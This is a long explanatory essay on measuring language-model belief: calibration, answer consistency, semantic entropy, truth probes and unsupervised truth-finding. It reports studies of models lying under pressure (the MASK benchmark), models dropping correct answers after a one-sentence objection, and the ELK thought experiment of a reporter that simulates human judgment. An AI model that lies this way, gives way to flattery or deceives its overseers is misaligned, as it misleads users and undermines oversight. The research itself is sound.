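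Lin and colleagues worry that a model might only be imitating a calibrated person, and good scores wouldn't rule this out. Such a model would write "70%" wherever a careful expert would, and on average the expert's 70% claims would be right 70% of the time. Lin and colleagues reply that GPT-3 is unlikely to be misrepresenting its confidence if it is well calibrated on diverse questions after this training.

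This is a reasonable reply for arithmetic. They chose the subject because GPT-3's abilities differ greatly from a person's. It beat most people on a computer security quiz but was much worse at problems like 2 × 3 × 7, so it had no person with the same pattern of mistakes to copy. They also found that meaningless names for the confidence levels worked slightly better than words such as "lowest", so the model wasn't relying on how people use those words. The reply is weaker for ordinary facts, because the training text includes writing by many well-informed people whose confidence a model could imitate.

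Tian, Mitchell and colleagues (2023), in *Just Ask for Calibration*, asked chat models to state a probability without training them to do so. They compared this with sampling ten answers per question and using the share that matched the most common answer as the model's confidence. On 1,000 trivia questions, GPT-4's calibration error was 0.078 with the sampled share and 0.024 with the stated probability. On TruthfulQA, which tests common misconceptions, the errors were 0.445 and 0.350, so the stated probability was again better but still badly calibrated.

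Asking GPT-4 for four possible answers, with a probability for each, reduced the TruthfulQA error to 0.198. Tian's group took the idea from psychology, where people become less overconfident after considering alternatives. The method resembles Kadavath's list of five answers. Having the model reason step by step before answering did not improve its stated confidence. These are old models, but the gap between their results on trivia and on misconceptions suggests that a method that works on one may not work on the other.

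### Why sampling probability is not confidence

A model's sampled answers and its stated confidence disagree a lot. *Express Your Doubts* (Wagner and Abend, 2026) argues that they should disagree, because they are different quantities.

Suppose a model is 70% sure that the answer to a question is A and 30% sure it is B. If it always answers A, it will be right on 70% of such questions. If it answers A 70% of the time and B 30% of the time, it will be right on only 0.7² + 0.3² = 58% of them. Training that rewards correct answers therefore pushes the model towards always answering A. The sampling probability of A will approach 100%, although the model should still be only 70% confident.

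Wagner and Abend give the example of two models asked for an economist's date of birth. One says "March 22, 1958", and the other gives the same date but adds that it isn't sure. Both models should give that date every time unless they have a better candidate, so we can't tell from the sampling probability which is more confident. Wagner and Abend think researchers make a category error when they call a model overconfident because its sampling probabilities exceed its rate of correct answers. They recommend asking the model to write out the probabilities. A model that is 70% sure then has no reason to exaggerate, because "70%" is the most accurate reply.

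This is a good argument for asking about confidence separately, but it is also a problem for P(True), which is itself the probability of a token. If training rewards correct verdicts, a model that is 70% sure an answer is right should reply "True" every time. Pretraining, by contrast, favours probabilities that match frequencies in the text. P(True) is therefore easier to interpret as a base model's confidence than as a chat assistant's, and Kadavath's group mainly studied base models. Tian and colleagues' results for ChatGPT are consistent with this. On trivia, the calibration error was 0.164 when they estimated P(True) from how often the model replied "True", and 0.068 for stated confidence.

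The argument doesn't show that an assistant's token probabilities are useless. Kadavath and colleagues tested a model after reinforcement learning from human feedback, and its probabilities looked very badly calibrated. But raising the temperature to 2.5, which spreads the probabilities out, largely fixed this on three tests. The probabilities had become too extreme, but they still contained information about which answers were correct.

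Wagner and Abend accept that current models often state poorly calibrated probabilities. They see this as a flaw that better training could fix, whereas a model that concentrates its answers on its best guess is doing what its training rewards.

### Two recent models

In September 2026, DeepSeek Flash and Claude Sonnet 5 were the subjects of a small comparison of these measures by Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026), in *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*. Each model answered 100 trivia questions and stated its confidence in the same reply. In a second call, it reported P(True) for that answer, here as a written number and not a token probability. It then answered the question three more times, and Meyer's group recorded how many of the new answers matched the original. After they dropped one question with a disputed answer, about the origin of French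 fries, the AUROCs were:

| Measure | DeepSeek Flash | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence stated with the answer | 0.956 | 0.937 |
| P(True), reported afterwards | 0.920 | 0.959 |
| Agreement among samples | 0.765 | 0.790 |

Both kinds of self-report did much better than agreement, partly because three extra samples allow only four possible agreement scores, which produces many ties. But all three extra samples repeated the original mistake for four of DeepSeek's nine errors and two of Sonnet's eight, so more samples might not have exposed those errors either.

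With so few errors, the smaller differences in the table mean little. Moving one of DeepSeek's nine errors from the bottom of the ranking to the top would change its AUROC by 0.11, so the study can't establish whether stated confidence or P(True) is better. The results show more clearly that the two aren't interchangeable. DeepSeek's answers were correct 90.9% of the time, and its stated confidence was close to that, but its P(True) averaged 77.6%.

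Meyer and colleagues also tested whether the wording of the request matters. They kept each answer fixed and asked for the confidence again, once with a paraphrase and once as the probability that the answer was wrong, which they subtracted from 100%. The scores moved by 4.3 to 8.4 percentage points on average. The rewording alone moved between 4% and 9% of answers across an 80% threshold, so a program that accepted only answers rated above 80% would have accepted them under one wording and rejected them under another.

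This is awkward for the first view, because the claim and the model are the same in both cases, so the belief should be too. Small changes could be measurement noise, as when a person says "80%" one day and "75%" the next. But between 4% and 9% of the scores, depending on the model and the wording, moved by at least 20 points.

### When guessing pays

A model's answers can also differ from its beliefs because of how developers test it. Kalai and colleagues point out that most tests give one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model that is 5% sure of a date will score 0.05 on average by guessing and zero by abstaining. Abstaining never scores higher than guessing, however unsure the model is. Of the ten popular tests they examined, nine gave no credit for "I don't know" and the other gave partial credit.

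Developers who select models for high scores will therefore tend to get models that guess. A confident-sounding answer from such a model shows only that the model had no better guess, so reading the answer as a belief would be a mistake.

Kalai's group propose stating a confidence threshold t in the instructions and deducting t/(1 − t) points for each wrong answer. If the model's confidence is p, its expected score for answering is:

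p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t)

This is positive only when p is greater than t. At t = 0.5, a wrong answer loses one point, and a model that is 70% sure gains 0.4 points on average by answering. At t = 0.9, a wrong answer loses nine points, and the same model would lose two points on average, so it should abstain. The rule rewards the model for using its confidence to decide whether to answer.

Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* (2026), a current test of factual recall, uses much the same scoring as t = 0.5. It rewards correct answers, penalises wrong ones and doesn't penalise abstaining. Gemini 4 Carbon leads with a net score of 54, followed by Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. Fable has the highest accuracy, at 68%. If the net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, Fable was wrong on about 22% of the questions.

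The test's "hallucination rate" is the share of wrong answers among responses that were not correct. Carbon's was 11%, which implies that it got only about 59% of the questions right but 5% wrong. It came first because it abstained on most of the questions it couldn't answer. Gemini 4 Argon had the lowest rate, 4%. When Artificial Analysis (2025) launched the test with an older set of questions, the lowest was 28%, for Claude 4.5 Haiku. These rates are only indirect evidence about confidence, because they also depend on how willing a developer has made its model to decline to answer.

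In Scale Labs' *Humanity's Last Exam*, models answer 2,500 difficult questions from experts and give a confidence estimate with each answer. The top model on its leaderboard has an accuracy of 54.8% and a calibration error of 39 points. The next two have almost the same accuracy, 46.5% and 46.4%, but their calibration errors are 20 and 51 points. The third model would get about the same error if it claimed 97% confidence in every answer.

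The incentive to guess doesn't excuse these errors, because the ranking depends on accuracy alone, so a model can guess to get a point and still report that it is only 5% sure. The choice of questions is a better excuse, because the organisers accepted only questions that several leading models of the time had got wrong. The test therefore contains an unusual number of questions on which models are likely to be confidently wrong. Neither test focuses on popular misconceptions.

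### What "True" refers to

A high P(True) could mean that the model has concluded a claim is correct, or that it expects people to call it correct. Kadavath and colleagues say their question is about "accepted truth in the wider world (i.e. according to humans)". The two readings imply the same rating for most trivia, but different ratings for the false claim that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis, if enough people accept it.

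Wagner and Abend cite a 2022 survey in which about 10% of American adults said that the Earth is flat. In their view, a model that predicts what a random American adult will say should give that answer a probability of about 10%, while a model with access to the scientific evidence should give the claim itself a far lower probability. Researchers can request the second figure by asking for an explicit probability, but the model may not supply it.

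Kadavath's group admit that their analysis doesn't make this distinction. They note that pretraining is a form of human imitation, and that the most interesting cases are those where a system knows something that conflicts with what people think.

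## The view that a model believes what it answers every time

A team led by Mesut Cicek of Washington State University gave ChatGPT more than 700 scientific claims and asked it to judge each one ten times, using identical prompts. According to HealthDay's *AI Gets a 'D' When Judging Scientific, Medical Claims* (2026), about 80% of its verdicts were right, but on several claims it answered "true" five times and "false" five times. Anyone who read only one of those ten verdicts could have mistaken it for the model's opinion. Under the second view of belief, the model believes only the answers it gives every time without pressure from the prompt, so it has no opinion on these claims.

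### The case for stability

A person who knows a friend's birthday gives the same date each time they are asked, but a person who is guessing usually doesn't. The same goes for a model. If it picks at random from ten dates, the chance that five samples all match is 1 in 10,000, so five matching answers leave little doubt that something in the model makes that date more likely. If the model also gives that date when the question is reworded, a particular phrase in the question is unlikely to be the cause.

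This view also avoids a problem with asking a model to rate claims. A rating depends on how well the model assesses itself, and in Meyer and colleagues' tests, ratings changed when they reworded the request. Repeated answers require no self-assessment, because the tester only asks an ordinary question several times.

The tester also doesn't need access to the model's internals. *Principled Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Models via Multiple Testing* (2025) separates "black-box" methods, which use only the sampled answers, from "gray-box" methods, which also use the likelihoods of the model's outputs. Anyone can apply a black-box method to a commercial chatbot, even if its developer keeps those likelihoods private.

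A model is less likely to keep its answer when a question is reworded than when it is repeated. A Russian news report, *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* (2026), describes tests of climate knowledge by University College London and UNESCO, which included 12 languages besides English. For nearly half of the questions, the same model gave different answers depending on the language. A model could give one answer in every English sample and contradict it in every Spanish one, and each answer would look like a belief to a tester who worked in only one language.

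### Counting the answers

*Measuring short-form factuality in large language models* (Wei, Nguyen and colleagues, 2024) compares how often a model gives an answer with how often that answer is right. It uses SimpleQA, OpenAI's set of 4,326 short questions, each with a single undisputed answer. A typical question asks who received the IEEE Frank Rosenblatt Award in 2010. The researchers kept a question only if at least one of four answers from OpenAI's models was wrong. The best of the eight models they tested, o1-preview, got 42.7% right.

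Wei and colleagues asked each question 100 times at temperature 1, used software to group identical strings, and kept the most frequent answer. If a model is calibrated in this sense, top answers that appear 60 times in 100 are right 60% of the time. Accuracy rose with frequency in every model, and for o1-preview accuracy and frequency were roughly equal. When asked for a percentage instead, the models consistently overstated their confidence. But stated confidence did better than frequency in Tian and colleagues' trivia results for GPT-4, so neither measure is always better.

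Matching strings is a crude way to count answers, because "October 23, 2018" and "23 October 2018" are the same date but different strings. A model that varies its format will look less stable than it is. For studying misconceptions, the choice of questions matters more. About a third of the answers are dates and a quarter are people's names, and few of these facts have a popular wrong answer. When a model doesn't know such a fact, such as who won the Rosenblatt Award, its guesses are unlikely to agree, and this is when frequency works best as a sign of accuracy.

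Researchers also use frequency to choose an answer. In self-consistency, they sample several solutions to a problem and take the majority answer. Wei and colleagues note that Wang et al. (2023) found a similar link between frequency and accuracy on mathematical word problems. Correct solutions all lead to the same number, while mistakes in the working can lead to many different ones.

On a yes-or-no question, voting amplifies whichever answer the model already favours. If the model gives the true answer 70% of the time, the majority of 25 samples will be right about 98% of the time. If it gives the misconception 70% of the time, the majority will be right only about 2% of the time, although a single sample would be right 30% of the time. Winning the vote is also a lower standard than stability, since 13 answers out of 25 are enough.

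### Grouping answers by meaning

Farquhar and colleagues' semantic entropy, which they published in *Nature* in 2024, measures how far the samples are from unanimous. *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) traces it to two principles: high entropy in what a model generates indicates a lack of knowledge, and the measurement should apply to meanings, not strings of tokens. The simplest version works as follows:

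1. The tester samples several answers to the same question.
2. A second, smaller model groups the answers that entail each other.
3. Software works out each group's share of the samples, p.
4. It computes the entropy, H = −Σ p ln p, by adding up over all the groups.

Suppose a tester asks ten times whether cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis, and six answers are yes and four are no. The entropy is −(0.6 × ln 0.6 + 0.4 × ln 0.4), or about 0.67. A five-five split, like ChatGPT's on some scientific claims, gives 0.69, the maximum for two groups of answers. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give 2.30. If all ten answers mean the same thing, they form one group with a share of 1, and the entropy is 0. This holds whether the answers are true or false, because the formula uses only the share of answers in each group.

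*HalluScan* (2026), a comparison of methods for detecting false output, describes low semantic entropy as "suggesting factual grounding". This is an empirical assumption, and *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) gives one possible reason it often holds, that models' uncertainty is calibrated. But calibration holds only on average, and an error that a model repeats in every sample has a semantic entropy of 0, just as a well-known truth does.

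The score also depends on how the second model groups the answers. In the knuckle example, suppose three of the six "yes" answers say that cracking causes arthritis and three say that it raises the risk. If the second model classifies these as different claims, the groups become 3, 3 and 4, and the entropy rises from 0.67 to 1.09, though the answers are the same. *OpenHalDet* (2026), another comparison of detection methods, replaced the usual entailment model because that model wouldn't run in the study's software. The replacement didn't change the formula but could have moved answers from one group to another.

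The version in *OpenHalDet* weights each sample by its likelihood, so a tester can't use it on a chatbot that returns only text. *HalluScan*'s formula uses each group's share of the samples instead, so it works on such a chatbot.

Long answers need a further change, because two biographies of the same person may agree on the birthplace and disagree on everything else. *Reliability Scales Inversely* (2026) therefore scores one claim at a time. It takes 25 samples from the same prompt, sorts them by whether they support the claim, contradict it or do neither, and computes the entropy across the three groups. This comes closer to measuring belief in a particular claim, although a sample that doesn't mention the claim may have left it out only for lack of space.

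Even perfect grouping can't show how sure a model is. At temperature 0, all the samples should match, so the entropy should be 0 even when the model is completely unsure of the answer. And if training has taught a model to always give its best guess, as Wagner and Abend argue it should, the samples may agree at higher temperatures too.

### How MASK elicits a belief and then applies pressure

For the MASK benchmark, Ren and colleagues require more than a repeated answer. They define a model's belief as its answer to a factual question when it is under no direct pressure to lie, provided the answer is consistent with its replies to related questions. A model that believes Paris is the capital of France should name Paris when asked for the capital, and should also give directions to Paris when asked the way to the capital.

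The benchmark has 1,500 examples, 500 of which the organisers keep private. Each is built around a proposition that can be true or false, or that has a number to fill in, such as the US poverty rate in 2020. The test has five steps:

1. The tester asks a direct question three times in neutral terms. An example on Scale Labs' *MASK* leaderboard asks whether the San Diego Zoo has living woolly mammoths.
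2. If the three answers agree, the tester asks two related questions once each. (This step applies only to true-or-false propositions.) If any answers conflict, the model counts as having no belief.
3. Separately, the tester gives the model a scenario in which a false statement would serve some purpose. For the mammoths, it might cast the model as a publicist who has to sell tickets.
4. Another language model reads the replies and records what each one asserts. "Some people say" doesn't count as an assertion.
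5. Software compares the results. If the statement under pressure matches the neutral answer, the model was honest. If it contradicts the neutral answer, the model lied. A separate comparison of the neutral answer with the facts gives the model's accuracy.

Philosophers usually add that a liar intends the listener to accept the falsehood. Ren and colleagues try to build this intention into their scenarios, which include press statements and grant proposals that could plausibly mislead a reader, but they don't test for it. They also avoid phrases like "new evidence suggests", because these might lead the model to change its belief instead of hiding it.

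In one type of scenario, which makes up 27% of MASK's private set, the instructions give the model certain facts in private and encourage it to tell the user something else. For these scenarios, MASK takes the model's belief from the instructions rather than from answers to neutral questions, so it tests the stability of answers on only about three-quarters of the private set.

Ren and colleagues checked the automated results by labelling 150 examples by hand, and the final verdicts agreed with the automated ones 86.4% of the time. They also asked GPT-4o, once the pressure was removed, whether it had told the truth in its answers under pressure. Leaving out evasive answers, its replies matched the benchmark's verdicts 83.6% of the time. This is good evidence that GPT-4o could still produce the neutral answer after contradicting it, but weaker evidence that it lied deliberately, because a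 model that rereads a false statement can recognise the error without having intended it.

### Honesty, accuracy and scale

The 2025 results show how far honesty and accuracy can separate. These are four of the models that Ren and colleagues tested, where "neither" covers evasive answers, refusals and cases with no consistent belief:

| Model | Honest | Lied | Neither | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
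| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 47.6% | 26.6% | 25.8% | 82.2% |
| GPT-4o | 21.8% | 44.5% | 33.7% | 78.6% |
| Grok 2 | 14.2% | 63.0% | 22.8% | 72.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 13.9% | 13.1% | 73.0% | 23.0% |

GPT-4o was nearly as accurate as Claude 3.7 Sonnet but lied much more often. Llama 3.2 1B, a very small model, had the lowest lie rate in the study. The benchmark's honesty score is 100% minus the lie rate, so Llama 3.2 1B scores 86.9% and Claude 3.7 Sonnet 73.4%. But Llama 3.2 1B was explicitly honest less often than any of the other three. When it didn't lie, this was mostly because it evaded the question or had no consistent belief to contradict.

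This complicates the finding about scale. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of 0.87 with accuracy and −0.60 with the honesty score. Larger models also passed the belief checks more often, so they had more beliefs to lie about. When Ren and colleagues left out the examples on which a model had no belief, the negative correlation weakened. It disappeared when they also ran each scenario ten times and counted it as a lie if the model lied in any run. The results therefore support the claim that scale makes models more accurate without making them more honest, but not the stronger claim that it makes them less honest.

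The ten runs also show that a model's behaviour under pressure varies between runs. Claude 3.7 Sonnet lied in 26.6% of the scenarios on a single run, but lied at least once in 42.1% of them over ten runs. For GPT-4o, the figures were 44.5% and 63.0%. A model can therefore keep to its neutral answer on one run and contradict it on the next, with the same scenario and incentives.

Later models have scored much higher. On Scale Labs' leaderboard, which uses the private examples, the top two honesty scores in October 2026 were 96.28% and 96.13%. Claude Sonnet 4 (Thinking), a 2025 model, scored 95.33%, statistically tied with both. Among other 2025 models, the experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro scored only 55.93% and Mistral Medium 3 only 42.60%. This spread within a single year fits Ren and colleagues' suggestion that design and fine-tuning matter more to honesty than raw capability does.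 Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 72.27% in its ordinary mode and 82.13% when it reasoned before answering.

A model can score 95% without stating its belief in 95% of cases. Scale Labs reports that evasive answers and missing beliefs make up roughly 25% to 35% of responses, depending on the model. If that range applies to Claude Sonnet 4, the model stated its belief in about 60% to 70% of the examples, lied in about 5% and did neither in the rest.

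### How a misconception passes the test

Suppose a model says in every neutral reply that cracking one's knuckles causes arthritis. A scenario then casts it as a copywriter for a company that sells finger splints. There are four possible outcomes:

| Neutral answers | Statement under pressure | Honesty | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't cause arthritis | Doesn't cause arthritis | Honest | Accurate |
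| Doesn't cause arthritis | Causes arthritis | Lie | Accurate |
| Causes arthritis | Causes arthritis | Honest | Inaccurate |
| Causes arthritis | Doesn't cause arthritis | Lie | Inaccurate |

The third row shows the misconception. Its labels are right if the neutral answers express a belief, but the scenario barely tests the model's honesty, because it pushes the model towards what it would have said anyway. In the last row, the model counts as lying even though it tells the customer the truth.

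We would also expect the honest-but-inaccurate result from habitual imitation. A model that answers questions about knuckles with the usual folklore will do so in a neutral conversation, and probably in an advertisement too. Repeating the question can't distinguish this habit from a belief, because both produce the same answers.

MASK's related questions help a little in telling belief from memorisation. A model that had only memorised one sentence about knuckle cracking might say in its next reply that people worried about arthritis can crack their knuckles freely, and MASK would then count it as having no belief. But people who accept a myth also write about its consequences. They warn their children about the habit and blame it for a relative's bad hands. A model that imitated such writing well would pass all the consistency checks. Ren and colleagues take the greater consistency of larger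 models as evidence that models have beliefs, but larger models are also better at imitation.

Few of MASK's examples are likely to test this case. The scenario filter kept only false claims that people widely recognise as incorrect, which excludes many current misconceptions. A few may have entered the answer key by accident. For each proposition, Ren and colleagues took the answer from GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and had a person look it up only if the two disagreed. They later reviewed nearly every example by hand, but a falsehood that both models and the reviewer accepted would have become the "correct" answer.

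The climate study tested models on misconceptions more directly. Researchers asked 15 models to assess common false claims, such as the claim that CO₂ is not the main driver of climate change, and then argued with their answers. *ИИ теряет до 35% точности, если пользователь спорит о климате* reports that accuracy was the same whether the user claimed to be a climate scientist, a policy adviser or a sceptic, but fell by 30–35% after several rounds of arguing. In most cases where a model changed its answer, the sentence "I don't think that's right" was enough to change it.

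MASK would exclude the later rounds, because their counterarguments might have changed the model's belief. The first objection contained no evidence, so on the second view it counts as pressure, and the model still believes its original answer after abandoning it. This is defensible, since people also give way to avoid a quarrel. But we would normally say that someone who drops an opinion at the first objection held it weakly. Answer frequency under neutral conditions doesn't measure how weakly a belief is held, because a model could give the same answer all 100 times and still reverse it after a one-sentence objection.

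### Chatbots from one day to the next

Most of these experiments collect their samples within a short time. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, instead put the same 22 questions to leading chatbots every day for ten weeks in 2026. The questions ranged from simple facts to contested civic topics such as voter ID and support for asylum seekers. Full Fact's *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday* defines consistency as giving materially the same answer over time and when asked in different ways, which is close to the second view's standard.

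The chatbots answered many of the questions accurately, and on some of the more sensitive ones, none repeated the central misinformation. Full Fact found clear inconsistencies in only a handful of cases. *Beş yapay zeka sohbet botu doğruluk testine tabi tutuldu*, a Turkish news report on the study by TRT Haber, singles out one of them. When asked when England last won a major football trophy, several models answered 2025 on some days and 2022 on others. The correct answer was 2025, when the women's team won the European Championship.

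The comparison is less controlled than asking a fixed model 100 times, so it doesn't establish that those models had no belief about the trophy. A chatbot may search the web before it replies and find different pages on different days, and its developer may replace the model without notice. Either of these, or ordinary sampling, could explain the change from 2022 to 2025. The second view applies most clearly to a fixed model with fixed sources, which the public rarely uses.

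Facts also change. TRT Haber reports that on 15 September DeepSeek named Keir Starmer as the British prime minister, although Andy Burnham had taken over in July. A model trained before July could name Starmer in every sample, and that answer would once have been correct. Several chatbots also gave the weekly payment to asylum seekers as £8.86, although it rose to £9.95 in 2025. Chris Morris, Full Fact's chief executive, said the answers had the same confident tone whether they were correct, out of date or about something that hadn't happened yet. A tester who asked about the trophy a hundred times on a day when a chatbot answered 2022 might have got 2022 every time.

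## The view that belief is a state inside the model

On the third view, belief is a state of the model's activations, the numbers the model computes on the way from a question to an answer. The answer is indirect evidence of that state. This view allows for the possibility that a chatbot has the right year for a football trophy stored in its parameters even if it gives the wrong year a hundred times in a row.

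### Why a model might represent truth

Pretraining rewards a model for imitating text, so the model may learn to output common misconceptions. If developers then reward answers that people rate highly, the model may learn to output errors that the raters can't detect. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) argues that such a model could still represent whether a statement is true, because truth is useful for many tasks.

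*The Internal State of an LLM Knows When It's Lying* (Azaria and Mitchell, 2023) gives an example of how telling true sentences from false ones could help a model predict text. A text that contains the sentence "The sun orbits the Earth" is likely to add that people used to believe this. After "The Earth orbits the sun", it is more likely to move on to the other planets. A model will predict both continuations better if it can tell which sentence is true. Such a model could still write falsehoods, because it can't take back a token and may have few true ways to finish a sentence. When GPT-4 had to continue "Pluto is the smallest", it wrote "dwarf planet in our solar system", although Pluto is the second largest.

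Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2025), in *Emergence of Linear Truth Encodings in Language Models*, looked for evidence that falsehoods cluster. In a collection of news articles, annotators had marked as false 2.09% of the events they were certain about. The chance that two events from the same article were both false was 0.09%, about twice what it would be if false events were scattered at random, so one false statement is a reason to expect another in the same article.

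They then trained very small models on artificial sequences, each with two facts that were either both correct or both filled in at random. When there are many possible answers, a model that recognises which kind of sequence it is reading can lower its prediction loss on the second fact by up to one bit if half the sequences are true, and by about 0.08 bits if 99% are. The models first memorised the facts and later began to separate true from false sequences in their activations. But a "true" fact in this experiment is the one that appears most often in the training data, so the same process could give a model a representation of which claims are common in text.

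### Eliciting latent knowledge

Even if a model represents the truth, researchers still need a way to read that representation. *Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), an AI safety research group, explains why this is hard. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. A predictor takes camera footage and a planned series of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. Software then searches for actions whose predicted footage looks good to people.

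Some of those actions might swap the diamond for a fake or tamper with the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the predictor would have to represent the tampering somehow. The owners would therefore like to ask it whether the diamond is still there. They add a second output, called a reporter, and train it on scenes that are simple enough for people to label with confidence. Two quite different reporters would do well in this training:

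- A direct translator finds out from the predictor's own representation where the diamond is, and puts that into human terms.
- A human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the footage, and gives that as its answer.

The direct translator and the human simulator give identical answers on the training scenes, so the labels favour neither. They differ only when the footage would fool a person, and nobody can reliably label those scenes. But if people mislabel 10 of 1,000 training scenes because the footage fooled them, the simulator will match all 1,000 labels and the translator only 990, so training will favour the simulator.

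Christiano and colleagues mostly set such mistakes aside, because the problem arises even without them. But these mistakes are the main difficulty when the claims being labelled are popular misconceptions. A labeller who thinks that knuckle-cracking causes arthritis will mark the claim as true, and a reporter trained on that label will learn to classify it as true. Researchers can look up myths that others have debunked, but they can't correct for an error that everyone still makes.

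Extra training rules may not help either. One proposal was to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* gives a counterexample, in which the reporter uses that state as a random seed to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible. Its answers then vary with the predictor's state even though it is still simulating a human.

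The Alignment Research Center's *ARC's first technical report* describes the core difficulty as learning to map between an AI's model of the world and a human's. A predictor might record what is at each point in space, while a person thinks of the diamond as "in the vault" or "in the robber's pack". ARC rejects a training method if it can describe a plausible case in which the method fails. The vault example therefore shows only that good results on human labels don't rule out a system that has learned to simulate people, not that real systems will learn to do so.

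### How a truth probe is built

A truth probe is a simple kind of reporter for a language model. Researchers usually build one in four steps:

1. They collect sentences and label each one true or false.
2. They run each sentence through the model and record its activations at one layer (a stage of processing), usually at the last token.
3. They train a small classifier to predict the label from those numbers, without changing the model itself.
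4. They test the classifier on new sentences, preferably about a different subject.

Azaria and Mitchell used 6,084 sentences about cities, inventions, chemical elements, animals, companies and scientific facts. They made most of the false ones by swapping in a value from elsewhere in a reference table, such as an atomic number of 34 for hydrogen. They trained each probe on five topics and tested it on the sixth. At the best layer, average accuracy was 71% for OPT-6.7b and 83% for LLaMA2-7b, two small open models. When they gave OPT-6.7b some labelled examples and asked it directly, it got 54% right. A classifier built in the same way on BERT, an older language model, also got 54%, which suggests that the wording of the sentences didn't reveal which ones were true.

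The probe outputs a number between 0 and 1. OPT-6.7b assigned "The Earth is flat" about 18,000 times the probability of "The world is round and rotates", partly because the second sentence is longer. But the probe gave the first sentence a score of 0.03 and the second 0.62. The probe also made mistakes, such as giving only 0.05 to the statement that Kevin Durant is a "basketeer", a rare word for a basketball player.

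Researchers partly choose how high a probe's score must be to count as belief. With the obvious cutoff of 0.5, the best probe was right about only 64% of 245 sentences that OPT-6.7b had written itself. Azaria and Mitchell then used 30% of the sentences to choose a higher cutoff, about 0.88 on average, and accuracy on the rest rose to 71%.

In *The Geometry of Truth*, Marks and Tegmark (2023) first looked for the activations that affect whether a model judges a statement true. They gave LLaMA-2-13B the false statement "The city of Chicago is in Canada" and asked whether it was true. They then replaced its activations, one at a time, with those from the same prompt about Toronto, and measured how far each swap moved the answer towards "TRUE". One influential group of activations was at the end of the statement and its full stop, where the model could have summarised the whole claim.

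Their probe is simpler than Azaria and Mitchell's. It takes the average activation for true statements, μ⁺, and subtracts the average for false ones, μ⁻. The difference, θ, is the truth direction, and the score for a new activation x is:

p(x) = σ(θ · x)

Here σ is the logistic function, which turns any number into one between 0 and 1. If activations had only two numbers, with averages of (2, 1) for true statements and (−1, 1) for false ones, θ would be (3, 0). A statement with activations (0.5, 4) would score σ(1.5), or about 0.82. The second number has no effect because it has the same average for true and false statements.

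Not every model has a single truth direction. In LLaMA-2-13B, true and false statements of the form "x is larger than y" separated in one direction, while those of the form "x is smaller than y" separated in the opposite direction. In LLaMA-2-70B, both kinds separated in the same direction. Marks and Tegmark suggest that larger models develop more abstract representations, which may include a representation of truth.

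Researchers still use Azaria and Mitchell's method. *LUMOS* (2026) adapts it to multiple choice by scoring the activations for the question followed by each option and picking the highest-scoring one. In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained probes on TruthfulQA answers for 11 models. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.80 to 0.97 on held-out questions. They did far better than P(True) and semantic entropy on TruthfulQA, but only about as well on standard questions. The probes had an advantage over measures that need no training because they learned from labelled examples from the same test.

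### Finding a truth direction without labels

Burns and colleagues tried to avoid labels altogether, so that a probe couldn't learn the labellers' mistakes. Their method, contrast-consistent search (CCS), relies on the fact that "yes" and "no" can't both be the right answer to a clear question. It works as follows:

1. The researcher writes out each question twice, once with the answer "Yes" and once with "No". One of the two statements is true, but the method isn't told which.
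2. Software records the model's activations for both. It then normalises them by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" activations from each "Yes" activation, and the average of all the "No" activations from each "No" activation.
3. It trains a probe to turn each normalised activation into a probability that the statement is true.
4. To answer a question, it averages p(yes) and 1 − p(no). A result above 0.5 counts as "yes", once the researcher has settled which end of the scale means true.

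Training minimises this loss, averaged over all the pairs:

L = [p(yes) − (1 − p(no))]² + min{p(yes), p(no)}²

The first term is zero when the two probabilities sum to one. A probe could make it zero by assigning 0.5 to every statement, so the second term penalises any pair in which neither probability is close to zero.

Normalisation matters because an activation can depend more on a statement's final word than on whether the statement is true. In a simplified example, an activation is a single number. Ending in "Yes" adds 10 to it, being true adds 1, and being false subtracts 1. The question "Are cats mammals?" then has activations of 11 for "Yes" and −1 for "No", and "Is 22 + 59 = 237?" has 9 and 1. The averages across the two questions are 10 for "Yes" and 0 for "No". Subtracting them leaves 1 and −1 for the first question and −1 and 1 for the second, so the true statement in each pair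 now has the positive number.

Four possible probes would have these losses on the cat question:

| Probe | p(yes) | p(no) | First term | Second term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| σ(2x) | 0.88 | 0.12 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| σ(−2x) | 0.12 | 0.88 | 0 | 0.014 | 0.014 |
| Always 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Always 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

The first two probes have the same loss but give opposite answers. CCS can sort statements into two groups, but the loss doesn't show which group is true. Burns and colleagues calculated the accuracy both ways and reported the higher figure, so even a useless probe couldn't score below 50%. They describe a way to choose without labels, but didn't use it in the main tests. The loss also doesn't require the groups to be about truth, and *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024) notes that the most prominent difference left after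 normalisation may be something other than knowledge.

Burns's group tested CCS on six models and ten question sets, including film reviews, news topics and common sense. They left one model, T0, out of the averages because it had been trained on nine of the ten sets. CCS was right 71.2% of the time. Direct prompting was right 62.8% of the time, or 67.2% after a correction that made each model choose the two answers equally often. A probe trained with labels reached 83.7%. CCS also depended less than direct prompting on how the prompt was worded.

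The advantage varied a good deal between models. For T5, accuracy rose from 58.8% with corrected prompting to 71.5% with CCS, but for RoBERTa it fell from 64.3% to 62.1%. For GPT-J, the only GPT-type model, it rose from 56.0% to 61.7%. Probes trained on one set of questions usually worked about as well on another, so they weren't just learning which label was more common in one set. But deciding whether a film review is positive is quite different from deciding whether a widespread belief about the world is false.

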